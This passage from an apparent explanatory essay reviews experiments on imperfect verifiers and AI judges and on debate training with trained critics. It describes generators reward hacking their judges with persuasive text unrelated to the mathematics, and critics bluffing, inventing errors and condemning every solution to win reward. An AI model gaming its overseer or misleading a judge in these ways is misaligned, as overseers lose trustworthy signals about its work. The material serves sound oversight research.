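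A blind test of whether measurements made before training could predict the damage was also inconclusive. Still, the experiments are evidence against the idea that an overseer is safe simply because it is more capable than the model it trains. A judge about 15 times the size of the model it was training went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%. However, that judge gave a one-word verdict, while Zhu had in mind an overseer that checks thoroughly and questions the model about its reasoning.

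### When errors are only noise

In other experiments, reward training tolerated a surprising number of errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every result for a group of answers to the same problem, turning passes into failures and vice versa.

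The training method rewards each answer relative to the others in its group, so a reversal teaches exactly the opposite lesson. If reversals happen with probability p, the average lesson is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

times its normal strength. With 20% noise, 60% of the signal survives and still points in the right direction. At 50%, nothing is left. An 8-billion-parameter model that scored 0.89 with clean tests stayed within one point of that at noise levels up to 20%, and lost two points at 30%. The loss was larger from 40% upwards. The uncertainty is wider than these differences, so a loss of nearly three points at 20% noise remains possible.

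Corrupting single answers or tests did somewhat more harm than reversing whole groups. Replacing the tests with AI judges was a harder trial because the judges' mistakes are not random. In single runs, the best score was 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared to 0.90 for real tests and 0.49 before training.

The computer drew new errors every time a problem came up, so a wrong program that passed once would probably fail the next time. DeepMind's argument that a judge can still train bad behaviour away applies to random lapses like these. Suppose one judge misjudges 20% of all leases at random. Correct leases then pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so training favours the correct ones. Another judge has a persistent blind spot. It rejects 2% of correct leases and catches nearly every wrong one, but always accepts a rare kind that cites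 an irrelevant statute. If 60% of leases are correct and 1% are of the rare kind, this judge errs on about 2% of all leases. But the rare kind always passes, while correct leases pass 98% of the time, so with enough training the rare kind can come to make up most of the model's output.

The judge's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A mistake becomes exploitable if the judge makes it consistently and the model sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. It affects new questions only if it also involves a feature that the model can reproduce in other answers, such as a convincing style. In Yue and Vance's experiments, models memorised arbitrary wrong answers that the grader accepted, but this gave them no advantage on questions they had not seen.

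In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that real AI judges can work well. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 judges. The judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question, deciding on each criterion separately. Three leading models from different developers then scored the results.

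A judge's agreement with these reference models did not determine how well training went. On a mixed set of medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 0.33 to 0.37 when trained against a judge with an agreement score of 0.81. Another judge's agreement score was only 0.71, but its model reached 0.46. Gemma 4 26B came within 0.01 of the best judge's result on average, at roughly 1% of the estimated cost of grading with the reference models. Liu and colleagues had also found a weak link between agreement and results, but in their case it concealed failures.

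Some judges did fail. With a very weak one, the smallest model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03. Another judge, Qwen3 8B, had moderate agreement, but models of all three sizes ended up worse than before training, and the researchers could not explain why.

The study doesn't show that the successful models avoided reward hacking. Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for it, and the reference models might share the training judges' blind spots, as GPT-4.1 shared one with gpt-oss-120b. Answers to the legal and financial questions grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, the maximum allowed, and by the end 35% to 96% of them were cut off. The extra length may have added useful detail or may have been a way to collect more points.

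The separate criteria may have limited the effect of a persuasive overall impression, though criteria alone did not protect Liu and colleagues' stand-in, which gave a single score. The length of training may matter too. These runs lasted about 50 to 100 steps, while the exploit that fooled the gold-standard judge took hold only after several hundred. But Wang's weaker judges failed within about 20 steps, so a short run is not necessarily safe.

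## Whether a critic trained alongside the model keeps the overseer reliable

In most of those experiments, the judge had no help finding mistakes in the model's answers, whereas an amplified overseer does. If that help comes from the model in training, it should improve as the model does, and a judge that never changes might still keep up. Debate training is meant to work this way.

### A game with opposed rewards

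A generator writes an answer, a critic argues against it, and a weaker model judges. Training updates the generator and the critic but not the judge. If a share r of the judge's votes accept the answer, the generator earns r and the critic earns 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum. Irving and colleagues expected such a game to get harder as the players improve, because a better generator gives the critic a harder task, and a better critic does the same to the generator.

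Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong but persuasive ones. A critic that shows where the wrong answers fail might cut their acceptance rate to 20%, and the generator would then earn much more reward for correct answers than for persuasive wrong ones. But the critic also earns reward when the judge rejects a correct answer. If it learns to bring the acceptance rate for correct answers down to 20% as well, the generator's reward no longer favors them. So the method depends on it being easier to convince the judge of real flaws than of invented ones.

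The critic's incentive to invent flaws also grows as the model's answers improve. A critic that exposes only real errors can win half of its debates when half of the answers are wrong, but at most 23% when 77% are correct. To earn more reward than that, the critic has to get correct answers rejected.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which can solve about two-thirds of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker at these problems for most of the training.

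One model played both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. In both roles, it could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only what it wrote. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the average vote set the rewards. Critiques had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and longer ones lost reward.

The study compared debate with a baseline in which the judge read only the generator's solution. In a longer form of debate, the generator also replied to the critique. A model trained on the true answers served as an upper benchmark. The other versions used the true answers only for measurement.

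To track reward hacking, they measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Let a be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the correct answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 630 of the correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.61. If training makes the generator more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 690 correct answers and 240 wrong ones, the generator's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.93 while the coefficient falls to 0.33. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, which a count of wrongly accepted answers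 would not show. Kenton and colleagues counted any decline in the coefficient during training as reward hacking.

### What the critic changed

In the baseline, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems stayed near its peak.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
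|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat the baseline by 4.67 percentage points at its peak, and debate beat it by 2.11. Debate therefore achieved about 45% (2.11/4.67) of the gain from training on true answers.

The two-point gain is modest. The researchers put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. They give more weight to the finding that accuracy did not collapse. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they would stop training at the baseline's peak only by luck.

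The players' behaviour supports this reading. Without a critic, the generator learned to influence the judge with text unrelated to the mathematics. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. In debate, the generator's later answers did not contain such text, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the solution and the critique step by step.

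Part of the difference may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch of training data taught the model to write solutions. A generator that learns more slowly will take longer to find the judge's weaknesses. Slower learning can't easily explain why the tricks were absent late in training, but it does make debate look better in a step-by-step comparison.

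The debate safety case assumes that training brings the players close to an equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues tested a weaker condition by having generators and critics from slightly earlier and later points in training play one another. The generator showed no clear improvement after about 40% of the training steps, and the critic showed none after about 25%. They also saw no sign of cycling, in which each player forgets how to beat an old strategy. These results show that the game settled down, but a very different strategy that neither player had tried might still have beaten them.

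The experiments also suggest why hacking is so hard to avoid. When the model learned from a judge's rewards, its reward on new problems stayed close to its reward on the training problems. When it learned from true answers, the gap was much larger, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened it further. Kenton and colleagues infer that ways of convincing the judge can generalise more easily than ways of solving problems, because a judge may make the same mistake on every problem, while a mathematical skill applies only to some. Yue and Vance's models also kept their habit of writing long answers when given new questions.

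### A weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The baseline failed faster than it had with the normal judge. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the generator reply to the critic, which had not helped the normal judge, slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge trained a generator nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a critic alone.

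This is the most direct evidence for the idea behind amplification, that a model's own abilities can make up for those its overseer lacks. The debates were less reassuring. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing errors and making false claims about what the generator had written, and its valid points were largely about mistakes in copying. The generator answered with emphasis and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides than when it read only the critic's. The researchers call this a tentative positive sign, though they say they had hoped for different behaviour from the players.

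In a further test, the researchers instructed the generator to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but peaked at about the same level as before, because correct answers received higher rewards and the generator learned to ignore the instruction. With the handicapped judge, they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. This critic kept inventing errors throughout training and made the judge less reliable, yet the generator's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

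Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because reward can easily override an instruction, whereas a harmful aim learned in earlier training might persist. Reward also overrode good instructions. By default, they told the critic to act as an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution.

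### What happens without a word limit

The word limits were important to this result. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's texts grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer texts. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, "hacking the judge is the default outcome" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. At the 150-word limit, the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy held.

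If the critic always convinces the judge to reject, every answer earns close to zero reward, and the reward separates good answers from bad no better than if the judge always accepted. In effect, the critic had replaced one form of reward hacking with another, in which the judge rejects too many answers.

Short critiques prevented this, but their brevity would be a greater drawback on harder tasks. A hundred words may be enough to show that a solution divides by zero, but not to explain how two distant clauses in a lease work together. The researchers acknowledge this and list less restrictive ways of balancing the game among the main open problems. They also tried remedies that use no critic. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy, which later fell further.

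Another experiment shows that the reward has little to do with honesty. The researchers froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but had trouble moving the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from. In ordinary debate, the critic doesn't even have an incentive to bring the judge to the correct verdict, since it earns reward for every rejection.

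### A similar experiment in which the critic misled the judge

At about the same time, another research group ran a similar experiment in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. The debaters were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the problems came from MATH, an older and easier collection of competition questions. The generator became more accurate, finishing between a generator trained only on the judge's verdicts and one trained on true answers. But in the longer version of the game, where the critic spoke last, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh and emotive terms.

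The generator's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Suppose the critic's attacks leave the judge accepting only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct, the judge's coefficient is just 0.19, but a correct answer is still four times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so training still pushes the generator towards correct answers. The push is weaker than with an undisturbed judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 60 points to 15. If the critic closes the gap completely, the push disappears.

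Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and spot the errors in most solutions. They think this is why the other group had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all the weights.

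The length of the critiques may matter just as much. A turn of 768 tokens is several times as long as the longest critique that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and when they lifted their limit, their critic came to dominate too. If length is the reason, the two experiments' results are consistent. However, the other group's main comparison came from a single random starting point, and nobody has yet varied task difficulty and critique length separately. That group attributes its critic's dominance to the rules of the game, which gave the critic no reason to be honest and let it have the last word. It has suggested penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players make their final statements at the same time.

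### When a critic has something to add

Testing whether a judge can benefit from a critic at all is simpler, since it requires no training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five strong models with weaker judges. The stronger model wrote an answer, and a critic, played by the same model, said whether it agreed and why. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the stronger model argued for its own answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples.

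Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores badly. Transcripts were also reviewed to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the matter for itself.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
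|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler judge instructions. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Their false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before. Reducing false positives matters more for training than reducing false negatives, because a false positive rewards the model for a wrong answer.

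Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that only the successful pairings met. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge at this, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by less than a point. The judges in these pairings also stopped checking once they had a critic to read, and just summarised what it said. In all five pairings a model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

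Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the study can't show which matters more, and five pairings is a small sample. Still, developers could measure both before training anything. For the overseer in Christiano's plan, the first condition is a version of the requirement that assistance add something the human lacks. The second requires the human to keep thinking after an assistant has spoken.

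The critics in this study were free to agree with an answer and had not been trained to win, so a judge could learn something just from whether a critic objected. Training could undo either condition. A critic rewarded with 1 − r will come to object to everything, as Kenton and colleagues' critic did. The judge then learns nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and can benefit only by checking the content of the objection. A critic that passed the test before training may therefore fail it afterwards without becoming less capable.

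### Does the critic need to be trained?

If untrained critics can help this much, it is not obvious that developers should train them to win. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). To avoid the cost of reinforcement learning, the group imitated its effect with best-of-n sampling. For each of 28 hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 texts per question. A weaker Qwen model scored every exchange.

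The group applied the method to both players. The critic keeps whichever of m critiques lowers the judge's score the most, and the generator keeps whichever of n solutions scores best after that. With unlimited samples, the generator would choose the answer a that achieves

maxₐ min꜀ J(a, c)

where J(a, c) is the judge's score for answer a after reading critique c.

On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the generator win more often but be right less often, which is a sign of overoptimization. Adding a critic reversed this. A critic also reduced the problem on formal Lean proofs. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. Strengthening the critic by letting it choose the best of ten critiques did not measurably change accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a reply from the generator helped on programming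 and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. There, giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

A stronger critic did matter on some individual questions. For five of the ten programming questions, more selection turned up critiques with a worked counterexample, which is enough to convince almost any judge. On another question, no critique contained a valid counterexample, and selecting for the most damaging critique made the results worse.

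A follow-up analysis, posted as a comment on the study, found that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Choosing the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions when the generator could reply. For example, suppose the judge gives a wrong answer scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 after three different critiques, the last of which finds the flaw. It gives a correct answer 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, because the last critique convinces it of a flaw that doesn't exist. Averaging favors the correct answer, 0.55 to 0.53, but counting only the most damaging critique favors the wrong one, 0.10 to 0.05.

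This conflicts with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which frozen critics did no better than no critic at all. They concluded that the critic has to train together with the generator. The difference in method may explain the conflict. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions to a single question cannot produce a habit that works on every question, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that reinforcement learning might favour such habits. A generator trained for thousands of steps against a frozen critic could learn what that critic overlooks, just as models have learned what frozen judges overlook. However, Kenton and colleagues give few details of their frozen critics, and the 28 questions may have been too easy once any critic was present. Arcadia Alignment regards the matter as unsettled.

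If an amplified overseer uses a frozen critic, the critic may fall behind the generator. A critic trained alongside the generator can keep up, but the training rewards it for misleading the judge. Averaging many critiques from a critic that isn't rewarded for winning might reduce that risk, but no long training run has tested this.

### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers can check whether a judge is right about mathematics and programming, but this also makes those fields poor models of the work that requires an amplified overseer. Kenton and colleagues point out in their own summary of the research that even a coding agent should write code that people can maintain, which no test suite measures. A false step in a proof is false however confidently the generator defends it, but there is much more room for argument about whether a lease is fair or a research plan is promising. On such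 questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is only plausible.

Checkable tasks can also make debate look worse than it should. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. An answer may still be right when the critic exposes a real flaw in the reasoning, so the judge has to work out the solution itself, which is much harder than confirming one flaw. The critic's job might be easier in tasks where the reasoning is what matters.

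The judge also had a similar design and similar training data to the model it judged. That suits a future in which each generation of models oversees the next, but it is a poor guide to how well people would judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges did better than several AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers chose the judges so that about half began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate, who might be on either side, did not raise it.

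The effect of debate varied among AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The AI judges mostly knew the facts beforehand, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers they could be talked out of. In panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members gave up a correct view more often than a wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. People did best, at 65%, when they voted without discussion and each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence.

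People's 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. The researchers also assigned the debaters their sides and did not train them, so no debater had learned from thousands of earlier verdicts what persuades people. Engels and colleagues' debate game had the same limitation. The claims were outside mathematics but still had known answers, which the researchers needed to score the judges.
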